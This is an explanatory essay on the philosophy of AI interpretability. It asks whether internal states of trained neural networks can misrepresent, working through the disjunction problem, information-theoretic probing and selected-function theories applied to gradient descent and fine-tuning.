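# Misrepresentation and goal-directedness in trained neural networks

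## Representation, error and why correlation is not enough

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose its layout and a procedure for adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside it, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers who study how these networks work often describe parts of them as representing things, such as a horse in a picture or the subject of a sentence. Such a part misrepresents when it represents something that is not so. Philosophers have argued for decades about what physical facts could make a state of an animal's brain mistaken. The same question arises for trained networks, because a researcher who finds a puzzling internal state needs to know whether it means something unusual or means something ordinary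 and is mistaken.

### Networks, features and probes

During training, a language model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed, averaged over a large amount of text. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower this loss. The loss is the model's training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers. It can differ from the intended purpose, which is what the people who build or use the system want it to do. For example, a company may want accurate answers, while the loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the text.

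As an input passes through the network, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the whole list marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, describes an ideal neuron that takes a high value at the word "blue", stays near zero elsewhere, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. But a neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions or units in the activations that they treat as carrying one meaning. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict the presence of its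 concept, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept.

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations, to find out what those activations contain. The simplest probe multiplies the activations *h* by a table of weights *W*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into a prediction. Harding describes the procedure in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A researcher labels a set of inputs (as nouns or verbs, for instance), fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. A high score shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

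In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation", but philosophers use the word more strictly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle, which is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from the content, which is the outside condition that the state represents. The content determines what would make the state correct. A belief that today is sunny is true on sunny days and false on others, and a state that could never be false would hardly be a belief about the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this with the "natural meaning" of smoke. Smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire only if there really is a fire, whereas people often think things that are false. A theory of what network states represent therefore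 has to allow for states that are wrong.

### The horse and the cow at night

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought this problem to interpretability in a dialogue built around an old philosophical example, in which someone glances out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. Suppose, similarly, that an image generator, whose task is to remove noise from pictures, has a direction in its activations for horses. When it is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse direction becomes active, and the network cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. The obvious description is that the network has made a mistake.

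Correlation is not enough to explain what the horse state means, although the most natural theory is that a state means whatever it correlates with.

1. An internal state means whatever reliably goes together with its being active.
2. This state becomes active for horses, and it also reliably becomes active for cows seen at night.
3. So the state means "horse or cow at night".
4. The animal in the picture is a cow at night, and hence a horse or a cow at night.
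5. So the state is correct.

The same argument applies to other errors. If the state also fires for a shaggy dog in fog, dogs in fog become part of its meaning and that error disappears too. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984. It is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If beliefs of that type represent whatever causes them, the content of her belief is "a cat or a small fox", and her belief is true.

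Steps 2 and 4 are hard to dispute, so anyone who wants to count the response to a cow as a mistake has to reject or repair step 1. Requiring only a strong correlation, so that a few cows do not matter, does not repair it, because the disjunction "horse or cow at night" always correlates with the state at least as well as "horse" does. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 pictures show horses and 20 show cows at night, and that the state fires for exactly those 520. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing tells about another, is about 0.88 bits between the state and "horse". Between the state and "horse or cow at night" it is just under 1 bit, the most that any description could reach here. A researcher who looks for the best-correlated description will therefore pick the disjunction, which counts none of the state's responses as errors.

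Another repair is to let the correlation under normal conditions determine what the state means. Only horses activate the state in good light, so perhaps it means "horse" and its activation by a cow in the dark is an error. Fodor had two replies, and both apply here too. First, the correlation in good light fits "horse" and "horse in good light" equally well. Second, even if the state means "horse" in good light, something has to explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark, when a different correlation holds. Saying that the correlation in good light is the one that counts assumes the standard that the theory was supposed to supply.

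One could also accept the conclusion that networks never misrepresent anything, but this would rule out a whole class of explanations for their errors. In Harding's toy example, the language model BERT has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That suggestion may well be false, but it is the kind of explanation people want to be able to find when a system fails, and it makes sense only if an internal state can misrepresent a word.

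### Why more information does not help

Perhaps correlation is simply too crude, and a better measure of what the activations contain would reveal the error. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, followed that idea to its end for probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property *T*, such as part of speech, and the activations *R*:

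I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before the activations are known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss cannot fall below that remaining uncertainty, so a better probe gives a closer estimate of it. They conclude that researchers should use the strongest probe available, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

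However, a researcher would learn nothing about the network from the strongest possible probe. Processing data cannot add information about the property *T*, so the network's activations for a sentence (its embeddings, *R*) carry at most as much as the sentence *S* itself: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R). If no two sentences ever produce the same embeddings, then some function turns the embeddings back into the sentence. That function is also only processing, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), and the two quantities must be equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information sentences carry about their own grammar, which is a fact about the language.

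Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that embeddings are unique, which they considered a mild assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved the corresponding property for transformers, the design behind current language models: different input texts lead to different activations, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two texts that produced the same activations, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations.

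Even if the researcher's explanation of "waltzes" is right, the activations still determine the whole sentence, so they carry everything it reveals about the word's part of speech. An ideal probe could read "noun" off the same activations that led the network to treat the word as a verb, so measuring information would not reveal the error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about people. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach left for things on the right. Their visual system clearly seems to have the locations wrong, yet it holds as much information about them as anyone else's, in flipped form.

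Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that representations can still differ in how easily the information can be extracted. Their experiments show that this matters in practice. On part-of-speech labelling in eleven languages, the estimates for BERT were higher than those for simple word vectors that ignore context in only five, and in several languages BERT came out slightly behind. In theory BERT cannot come out behind, but the probes had too little data to extract all the information. Taking ease of extraction into account also makes something like error possible again. If only a simple decoder counts, one that draws a single straight boundary through the space of activations, then some dark cows may fall on the horse side of the best available boundary, and Baker and colleagues allow that such cases may count as misrepresentations.

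That verdict still depends on what we choose to treat as the decoder's purpose. With the same boundary, the decoder makes a few errors if its purpose is to detect horses, but none if its purpose is to detect whatever falls on the near side of that boundary.

Philosophers often object that probing tests for the wrong thing. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that the general problem is its reliance on information, meaning correlation with earlier states of the world, when it also matters how the rest of the system uses a state. Researchers can test for use by intervening, for example by removing the horse direction from the activations and observing how the output changes. This improves on probing alone because it rules out information that the network doesn't use. But it doesn't decide between the two contents, because if later layers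 treat horses and dark cows alike, removing the direction will disrupt the processing of both.

### When a mistake looks like a second meaning

Interpretability researchers face the disjunction problem when they label what a state represents. Suppose the hundred pictures that activate the state most strongly show ninety horses and ten cows in the dark. The state may represent horses, with the ten cows as errors. But researchers would usually call it a mixed feature or a polysemantic neuron, and might label it "horses; also dark cows" or look for a cleaner direction that responds only to horses. That direction may not exist, because this could be the network's only horse state, which the rest of the network uses whenever horses matter.

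Baker and colleagues describe a parallel in neuroscience. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds to faces, and people also tend to see faces in electric outlets. Suppose the region responds to faces and outlets in the same way. Judged by its responses alone, it represents "faces or outlets" and never errs. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume that its task is to spot other people.

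A state that really does mean "horse or dark cow" can produce the same list of pictures. That grouping may be useful in some networks, for instance if every later step needs only "large animal, keep away". The response to the ten cows is then as correct as the response to the ninety horses, and a researcher who reports a faulty horse detector is reporting an error that doesn't exist. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence beyond the list, about how later steps use the state and what training rewarded.

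Comparing the network with an algorithm raises the same difficulty. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that nearly matches a simple algorithm. The network treats two inputs as the same when the algorithm distinguishes them, and then gives the wrong label. The paper argues that it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting those inputs, and that this may help explain the wrong label. That seems right, but only if something picks out this algorithm as the one the network was supposed to follow. A network that matches one algorithm imperfectly will match some other, clumsier algorithm perfectly, and judged against that algorithm it made no mistake.

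### The researcher's label and the network's own lights

In practice, a researcher chooses the property of interest, such as "horse", labels the pictures accordingly, and counts a mismatch as an error. Harding acknowledges that her framework stipulates the task. On her account, a state is incorrect when it leads the rest of the system to treat an input as having a property it lacks. Stipulating the task is often enough for debugging a product. If customers want cats sorted from raccoons and the classifier labels a raccoon "cat", it has failed them, whatever its internal states mean.

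A label of this kind gets its meaning from the people who apply it, though. The percent sign means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, and a sentence in an encyclopedia can be false because its readers and writers give its words their meaning. Theories of mental content are meant to explain how a state could be wrong without an outside interpreter, or, in Petersen's phrase, wrong "by its own lights".

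Petersen's example of a language model shows how far the two standards can differ. A model that writes "the Earth is flat" has produced a sentence that any reader can mark as false. But suppose the text is from a flat-Earth pamphlet, and "flat" is the next word. The loss at that word is about 0.1 if the model gave "flat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards the false sentence, and a model that predicts it is doing well by the only measure that shaped it.

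Such a model may still be wrong by its own standards, but a false output is poor evidence that it is. A better candidate for such an error might be an internal state that marks the pamphlet as a school textbook and so leads the model to predict the wrong words.

Defining a mistaken state as one that leads to bad predictions requires no outside labeller, but it doesn't explain error if correlation alone fixes meaning. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will expect to see a mane when a torch is switched on, and will see horns. That expectation is also an internal state, so if correlation fixes its meaning, "a mane" can stretch to "a mane, or horns on a cow at night", just as "horse" could stretch to include cows at night. The same problem recurs for any further state used to check the prediction, until something other than correlation distinguishes success from failure. In a trained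 network, the training objective is the obvious place to look, because training used it to score every prediction and adjust the network accordingly.

It is far from clear whether the training objective can supply a standard of correctness for a network's internal states, and three questions need answers. The first is where such a standard could come from, if neither correlation nor a researcher's label supplies one. The best-developed answer in philosophy appeals to function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to. The second is how training could select a part of a network for a job that the part then does badly. The third is how to interpret a network's internal states when some of them may be wrong.

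## How training can give a part of a network a function

The heart reliably pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but most people would say that the heart's function is to pump and that the noise is a by-product. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function, so it malfunctions. If a state inside a network could likewise have the function of becoming active when a horse is present, then its response to a cow at night could be a malfunction, and the network would in a sense have made a mistake. Theories on which content depends on function are called teleosemantic. They need an account of where functions come from, and they apply to neural networks only if training can give parts of a network functions.

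### Selected functions and causal roles

The usual account of function is historical. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, uses the water cycle to point out that this definition is too broad. Today's rain is there partly because earlier rain filled the seas it came from, yet it seems wrong to say that rain's function is to make more rain.

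Ruth Millikan, who worked out the most detailed version of the theory in 1984, excluded such cases by requiring both copying and selection. In Roloff's presentation of her definition, an item with a certain structure has the function of doing F if it meets three conditions:

1. Some of the item's ancestors did F.
2. Across a group that included those ancestors and also rivals without the structure, having the structure went together with doing F, partly because the structure caused the ancestors to do F.
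3. That correlation helps to explain why the item exists, for instance because it led to more copies.

In the heart, the structure is an arrangement of chambers and valves. Hearts with this structure pump better than others, and they also thump, so pumping and thumping both meet conditions 1 and 2. Only pumping meets condition 3, because the genes for such hearts spread as a result of the hearts circulating blood, and the noise made no difference. A malformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, since the conditions concern what ancestral hearts did.

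Karen Neander's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is narrower. By her definition, the function of a part of an organism is whatever earlier parts of that type did that both helped the organism's ancestors spread their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Networks have no genes, so no part of a network has a function in this sense. But Neander wrote the definition for physiology, and many philosophers who share her approach accept a broader one that allows for learning as well as evolution. In this broader sense, a thing's selected function is what things of its kind did that explains why they were kept or strengthened. Philosophers also call these etiological functions.

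In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed an account of function that doesn't depend on a part's history. He defined a part's function as what it contributes to a chosen capacity of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump if the chosen capacity is circulating blood, but to thump if it is producing sounds that a doctor can hear through a stethoscope. Interpretability researchers often assign functions of this kind, such as when they find that a component of a language model moves information from one word to another.

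A causal role leaves no room for malfunction, though, because it is something the part is actually disposed to do. A heart that can no longer pump has lost the role of pumping. Some defenders of causal roles reply that a part malfunctions when it behaves in a statistically unusual way for its kind. But damaged hearts would then count as normal if a disease damaged most hearts, and this test is hard to apply to a detector that exists only once, in one network.

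### Functions without offspring

Natural selection acts on populations in which some individuals leave more offspring than others. Training normally starts with a single network, which has no rivals or offspring and whose adjustable numbers, or weights, are random. At each step, the training procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

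Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. They argue that weight settings that reduce prediction error are more likely to survive, much as traits that increase fitness are, and that the finished weights therefore encode functions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a similar argument from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who see training as selection through learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this selection makes the functions of internal states stable enough that a network can apply a state correctly or wrongly. The comparison with evolution needs some defence, however, because nothing reproduces during training.

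Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, supplies most of that defence, although his subject is the brain. He proposes that a trait's function is the activity that led to its differential reproduction, or to its differential retention, within a population. The reasons he starts from for accepting the traditional theory are that it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents (the function of noses is to help people breathe, not to hold up glasses), explains why a trait is there, and allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. Garson argues that retention without reproduction does all of this equally well, so anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons should accept his wider one.

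Roloff retells one of Garson's examples, about an octopus. A neuron that responds to crabs has equally strong connections to a neuron that triggers attack and a neuron that triggers retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab fights back, and the pain inhibits the connection to the attack neuron. From then on, the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. The connection to the retreat neuron has survived because it causes the octopus to retreat from crabs. On Garson's theory, causing this retreat is now the connection's function, even though connections between neurons do not reproduce.

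This resembles training, but Garson also requires that the things in question affect each other's chances of survival. He illustrates this with an experiment from the 1960s in which researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal share of neurons that respond to both. The active connections must have driven out the inactive ones. Garson contrasts this with Hebb's rule, by which two neurons become more strongly connected if one often activates the other. No other connection has to weaken when this happens, so Garson thinks that Hebb's rule alone creates no functions. The requirement is also meant to exclude rocks on a beach. Harder rocks last longer than softer ones, but neither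 kind affects how long the other lasts, so being hard is not a function of the rocks.

Gradient descent seems at first more like Hebb's rule than like the process in the kittens, because it adjusts every weight and eliminates none. Whether it involves competition depends on how training uses the whole network's score to adjust each part.

### How pressure reaches a part

The simplest case has one part that feeds another. A detector multiplies the input *x* by a weight *w*, which gives an internal state *w·x*. The later part that uses this state is its consumer, and here the consumer multiplies the state by a second weight *v*:

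output = v · w · x

Let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and a target *t*. The slope of the loss with respect to *w*, meaning how fast the loss rises as *w* increases, is then

slope = (v·w·x − t) · v · x

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this slope, the learning rate, from *w*. Suppose that the input is 1, the target is 1, *w* starts at 0.2, the learning rate is 0.1 and only *w* changes. One step has opposite effects for two different consumers:

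| | Consumer with v = 2 | Consumer with v = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Output minus target | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Slope with respect to w | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| w after one step | 0.32 | −0.08 |

The two columns have the same input, target and initial detector. With *v* = 2, training strengthens the detector's positive response, and further steps move *w* towards 0.5. With *v* = −2, training reverses the response, and *w* moves towards −0.5. Both networks end up giving the correct output of 1, but training shapes their detectors to respond in opposite ways because their consumers use the detector's state in opposite ways. If *v* is 0, the consumer doesn't use the state, so the slope is 0 and the loss has no influence on the detector.

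Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion about brains. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, by Iwan Williams (2025), borrows an example from Nicholas Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. The colours might happen to match some pattern in the world, but no process in the brain is sensitive to them, so they do not represent that pattern. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) further argues that selection can fix the content of a state only where an organised system already uses that state. In a network, this organisation develops during training. If *v* changes too, the same step moves it from 2 to 2.012, or from −2 to −1.972, so the detector and the consumer adapt to each other.

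A second small network shows how detectors can compete. Suppose that two detectors with weights *a* and *b* respond to the same input, the output is 3*a* + *b*, and both weights start at 0. The target is again 1 and the learning rate 0.1. After one step, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, so the output is exactly 1 and training stops because no error is left. Without the other detector, *b* would have grown to 1. The more effective detector removed the error that the other would have learned from, rather as the active connections in the kittens took over neurons from the inactive ones.

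Many training procedures also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then keeps its size only if updates that reduce the loss keep restoring it, so the parts of the network that help to lower the loss persist, while the weights in other parts shrink toward zero. This is close to differential retention in Garson's sense, and the weights trained together on a single loss are a reasonable candidate for the population his account requires.

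Roloff doubts that Garson's notion of a population works even for the brain. Three rocks in a pile that all grind against each other would form a population, and competing neurons also compete with many other things, including neurons in other animals. This difficulty is less serious for a network, where the loss and the list of trained weights define the group. Roloff also objects that retention selects a whole individual with nearly all its properties, so it cannot identify one trait as the reason for survival. This objection is reasonable for a rock, but training adjusts a detector's weights separately and can strengthen its response to one input while weakening its response to another.

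Unlike natural selection, which favours variants that have already done well, gradient descent calculates what a small change would do and then makes it, without trying alternatives. At the first step, a weight may therefore change because of an effect it has not yet had. This difference matters less after many steps. Once *w* has reached 0.5 in the first network, any disturbance that moves it away will raise the loss, and further training will move it back. Similarly, what biologists call maintenance selection removes harmful mutations from a trait that has already spread.

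Shea's theory avoids much of the argument about populations. As Williams explains, Shea names three processes that stabilise a way of behaving: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual, and learning from feedback. An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. Gradient descent is learning from feedback, so it qualifies without needing offspring or rivals. The claim that training gives parts of a network selected functions is therefore well supported on Shea's theory, arguable on Garson's, and false on Neander's definition for physiology. Shea and Garson both require that the part is as it is because of what it does to the output, which is plainly true in the two-weight network.

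For the brain, Roloff prefers a different account of how parts get their functions, which can also be applied to networks. On Millikan's theory, a new structure can derive its function from the mechanism that made it. If evolution gave the brain a mechanism for strengthening connections that lead to success, a strengthened connection inherits the function of bringing about that success. Similarly, a training procedure has the function of lowering the loss, and the parts it produces could inherit the function of helping to lower it. But the procedure has this function because engineers designed it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a theory meant to explain how minds have content at all cannot, without circularity, rest on functions that depend on someone's intentions. Derived functions can still be useful for describing machines, but the standard they set ultimately comes from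 people.

### When only the whole network gets a score

One could object that training acts on the network as a whole and gives no part its own function, because the loss measures only the final output. Suppose a network recognises horses with three internal detectors. Detector A responds to horses and trams, B to trams and kettles, and C to kettles, and the output is A − B + C. A horse gives 1, a tram gives 1 − 1 = 0, and a kettle gives −1 + 1 = 0. The network classifies all three correctly, yet a researcher would not recognise any of its detectors as a horse detector.

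The objection is wrong if it means that selection must score each part separately to give it a function. Natural selection doesn't score hearts separately, since an animal survives or dies with all its organs, yet hearts have functions. Gradient descent is in one respect more precise than evolution, because it calculates a separate slope of the loss for every weight.

The example does show that the training pressure on each part depends on the other parts. While B cancels A's response to trams, that response causes no errors, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. If B disappeared, the response would cause errors and training would begin to weaken it. Training might therefore have strengthened A for its response to horses, while its response to trams was left over from the random starting weights and B later learned to cancel it. Or training might have strengthened the response to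 trams as well, because another part of the network relied on it. The finished weights can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the history of the training run.

Some parts of a network may have functions that no ordinary word describes, such as correcting errors left by several other parts. When a job is spread over thousands of weights, the whole group may be the smallest part with a describable function. Researchers therefore have to show that a particular direction or unit has a function of its own.

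### Other places to look for the standard

Selected functions depend on history, and critics of the theory have looked for other standards. The closest alternative is the intended purpose. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its designers meant it to be, regardless of any selection. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, applies this idea to the insides of neural networks. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

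It is harder to explain how the parts of a network have functions than how the whole system does, because no engineer wrote the parts. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. The 2026 paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. The minerals had the function of forming the plates because that is how they helped the concrete survive. Likewise, a component of a network has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows about it.

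This seems a good answer to Hurshman, since people often intend a result without knowing how it comes about. The paper's best argument is that interpretability researchers mostly want to predict and repair failures in the tasks people now use a model for, and a role that training stabilised for some other task may not help them. Unlike a causal role in Cummins's sense, a deployment function also allows for malfunction, because the system is supposed to behave in a certain way and a component can fail to make its characteristic contribution.

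If a component has the function of doing F only because it characteristically contributes by doing F, then a component that has never done F lacks that function and cannot fail at it. The account therefore works best for a part that usually helps and occasionally goes wrong. Under this account, a network also cannot be wrong by its own standard, because the standard comes from its users. Two users with different purposes will give the same part different functions at the same time.

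Other theories base a part's function on what it contributes now. Bence Nanay defines function by what would happen if the part did F. A stopped heart is for pumping because, in the nearest possible situations where it pumps, pumping helps the animal survive and reproduce. Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define a function as a stable contribution to the goals of organisms, including contributions that artifacts make to their users' goals. The appeal of both views is that a biologist can establish what an organ is for without knowing how it evolved. But a contribution made today can't explain how the part came to be there, which was one of Garson's reasons for looking at history. Nanay's view also depends heavily on how near the possible situations have to be. Hair that sensed approaching cars would help people survive, and the only reason sensing cars isn't a function of hair is that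 this possibility is too remote. Networks have no offspring, so applying these views to them means replacing fitness with goals. Those will usually be the users' goals, so the resulting functions will be close to deployment functions.

One could also count a response as a malfunction if future selection will remove it. This idea is most appealing for novel mistakes. A network whose training pictures included no cows at night has never been corrected for responding to one, but further training on such pictures would correct it. However, if only training that actually takes place counts, a network that its makers never change again has no functions. If hypothetical training counts too, one must specify its objective, because different objectives would correct different responses. Choosing the original objective makes that objective the standard for malfunction, so the appeal to future training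 is unnecessary.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object to relying on history for a different reason. They argue that the encounters between a frog's ancestors and flies lie outside the frog's brain, so they play no part in what the brain does now, and only an outside observer could use them to tell whether the frog is mistaken. In their view, a system represents something only if it can detect its own errors through failed expectations, as when a person expects a mane and then sees horns.

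Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya built a small simulated circuit to show how this could work. A "salt" unit is linked to two patterns, "looking" with "white" and "tasting" with "salty". White grains activate the unit. If the system then tastes them and no saltiness follows, the tasting pattern is only half complete. This activates an error unit, and the error units together suppress the "salt" unit. Ordinary feed-forward networks, in which activity runs only from input to output, have no such mechanism. A network of this kind might learn to classify faces as old by their wrinkles, and then classify a young face with painted wrinkles as old. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya say that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because the wrinkles were visible.

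A network that compares its own predictions with what happens can be wrong by its own standard in the most literal sense, and researchers can look for that comparison inside the network. A language model is a borderline case. It predicts the next word, but the training procedure, which is outside the network, compares that prediction with the actual word. As the model reads further text, it could also compare each new word with what it had predicted, but experiments would be needed to show whether a given model does this.

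This seems too narrow as a general account of error. If damage silences the error units, the circuit will go on treating sugar as salt without registering a failure, and it would be strange to conclude that the damage had made it infallible. Calling the error units broken assumes that they have a function, and the account doesn't explain where that function comes from. The objection to history also rests on a mistake about what history is meant to explain. The frog's evolution doesn't move its tongue today, but it does explain why the frog has a mechanism that moves the tongue in response to small dark things.

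### Chance networks, copies and new uses

These accounts differ most clearly on unusual cases. The best known is Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. It walks and talks as the original would but has no history of evolution or learning. The counterpart for machines is a network whose randomly chosen weights happen to match those of a trained one. Ordinary engineering practice also produces hard cases, because engineers routinely copy networks, train them further, or use them for tasks that nobody had in mind at the start.

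| Source of the standard | Weights that arose by chance | An exact copy | A new use without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected function | No functions until feedback has stabilised some behaviour | Same functions as the original | Functions stay the same |
| Deployment function | Functions as soon as people use it | Depends on what people use the copy for | Functions change at once |
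| Present contribution to goals | Functions if it stably serves someone's goals | Depends on what the copy contributes to | Functions change once the contribution is stable |
| Future selection | Depends on later training | May differ from the original | No change unless the new use leads to retraining |
| Failed prediction | Same errors as its trained twin | Same errors as the original | Same capacity for error |

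Cappelen and Dever (2024) note in *Making AI Intelligible* that a creature without a selection history, such as Swampman, has no selected functions and therefore, on the standard theory, no states with content. They call this arguably a bad result. According to Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman has no settled content, but thinks its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. Landau and Keren take this to support the case for content in language models, which learned even though they did not evolve.

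The result is easier to accept for the chance network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, so nobody will ever find one that matches a trained network by chance. If someone did, they could still describe what each part causes and predict the network's output from that of the trained one. But they could not correctly say that any part was there because of what it does, because its weights arose by chance.

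Chance also plays a part in ordinary training. Suppose that in the two-weight network *v* is 2 and *w* happens to start at 0.5. The output is already correct and the slope is 0, so training doesn't change *w* while it changes other weights in the network. This detector arose by chance, as do the mutations on which natural selection acts, but whether it has a selected function depends on why it stayed. *w* kept its value because the output was correct, and training would have corrected it if it had drifted. On Garson's theory, that is enough to give the detector a function, provided that the weights count as a population.

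A more technical problem is what counts as a copy. Millikan counts one thing as a reproduction of another if it resembles the other because of the other's properties, and would have been different had those properties been different. A photocopy meets this definition, but a child's left arm does not, because parents who had both lost their left arms would still have a child with two arms. A copied file of weights is like the photocopy, while activations are more like the arm, because the weights produce them afresh for each input, as genes produce arms. Millikan's theory allows both kinds of thing to have functions, and it lets a defective product keep its function if the same mechanism made it in roughly the usual way.

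The copy must also owe its existence to what its ancestors did. This often holds, because developers commonly train several versions of a model, keep the one that performs best and copy it to many machines. But a backup program copies networks regardless of how well they perform. The copy's detectors then have their structure because training favoured it in the original, but they are in the copy because the program reproduced whatever was there. Roloff's reconstruction of retained functions covers only later stages of the same individual, so it would need a further clause for copies. Adding one seems harmless, whereas denying functions to the copy would mean that moving a network to another computer removed every standard by which its states could be wrong.

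Deployment functions, by contrast, can differ between copies of the same network. If one copy answers medical questions and another writes fiction, the same internal state may have the function of tracking facts in the first and of keeping a story consistent in the second. This is reasonable for judging whether each product works, but less attractive as an account of what the state means, because the two copies can be identical inside.

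Further training can also change selected functions. Developers often fine-tune a language model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward. Williams argues that this gives the model a new standard of success. Training on text alone favours probable continuations even when they are false, as with the flat-Earth pamphlet, whereas feedback from people who judge honesty penalises an answer because it is false. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model trained only on text still succeeds at its task if it names Warsaw as the capital, but a model fine-tuned for true answers fails if it gives the same answer.

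The standard set by fine-tuning may not apply to every part of the network. Some philosophers of biology hold that recent selection determines a part's function, so a penguin's flippers are not for flying even though its ancestors' wings were. By analogy, a part that fine-tuning has reshaped has a new function, and a part that fine-tuning would have restored after any disturbance keeps whatever function it would have been restored to perform. But the fine-tuning examples may never activate some parts, so the new feedback neither supports nor corrects them. These parts may keep their old function for as long as it remains useful, or they may be vestigial, like an emu's wings. A fine-tuned model could therefore contain parts that should be judged by different standards.

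Putting a network to a new use without further training does not change its weights. Suppose a company takes a language model trained only on text and uses one of its internal states to flag angry emails from customers. Training produced this state because it helped predict words, and it may respond to polite letters that quote an insult, since the insult helps predict what comes next. The company counts these responses as false alarms, but the state is working properly when judged by its selected function, so an engineer who wants to remove them will have to retrain the model or find another state.

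## How a part can be selected for a function it performs unreliably

A part can exist because of a task at which it usually fails, though a researcher who finds a detector that is wrong nine times out of ten will probably decide that it must detect something else. *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Millikan, 1990) gives the example of a sperm's tail. The tail's function is to help the sperm reach an egg, but very few sperm ever do, because eggs are so scarce. Sperm have tails today because some earlier sperm used theirs to reach eggs. Far more sperm failed, but they left no descendants, so their failures don't help explain why the tail exists.

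For a part to have a selected function, earlier versions of it therefore need only have performed that function often enough to explain why the part is there. How often is enough depends on the benefit of a success and the harm of a failure. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers nearby dive for cover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan takes the splash to mean that there is danger at that place and time, because diving helped the beavers only when there was danger and otherwise wasted their energy. Suppose that staying on the surface during danger harms a beaver 100 times as much, on average, as a needless dive. Diving at every splash is then better than ignoring every splash as long as more than one splash in 101 comes with real danger.

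### Normal conditions are not the usual ones

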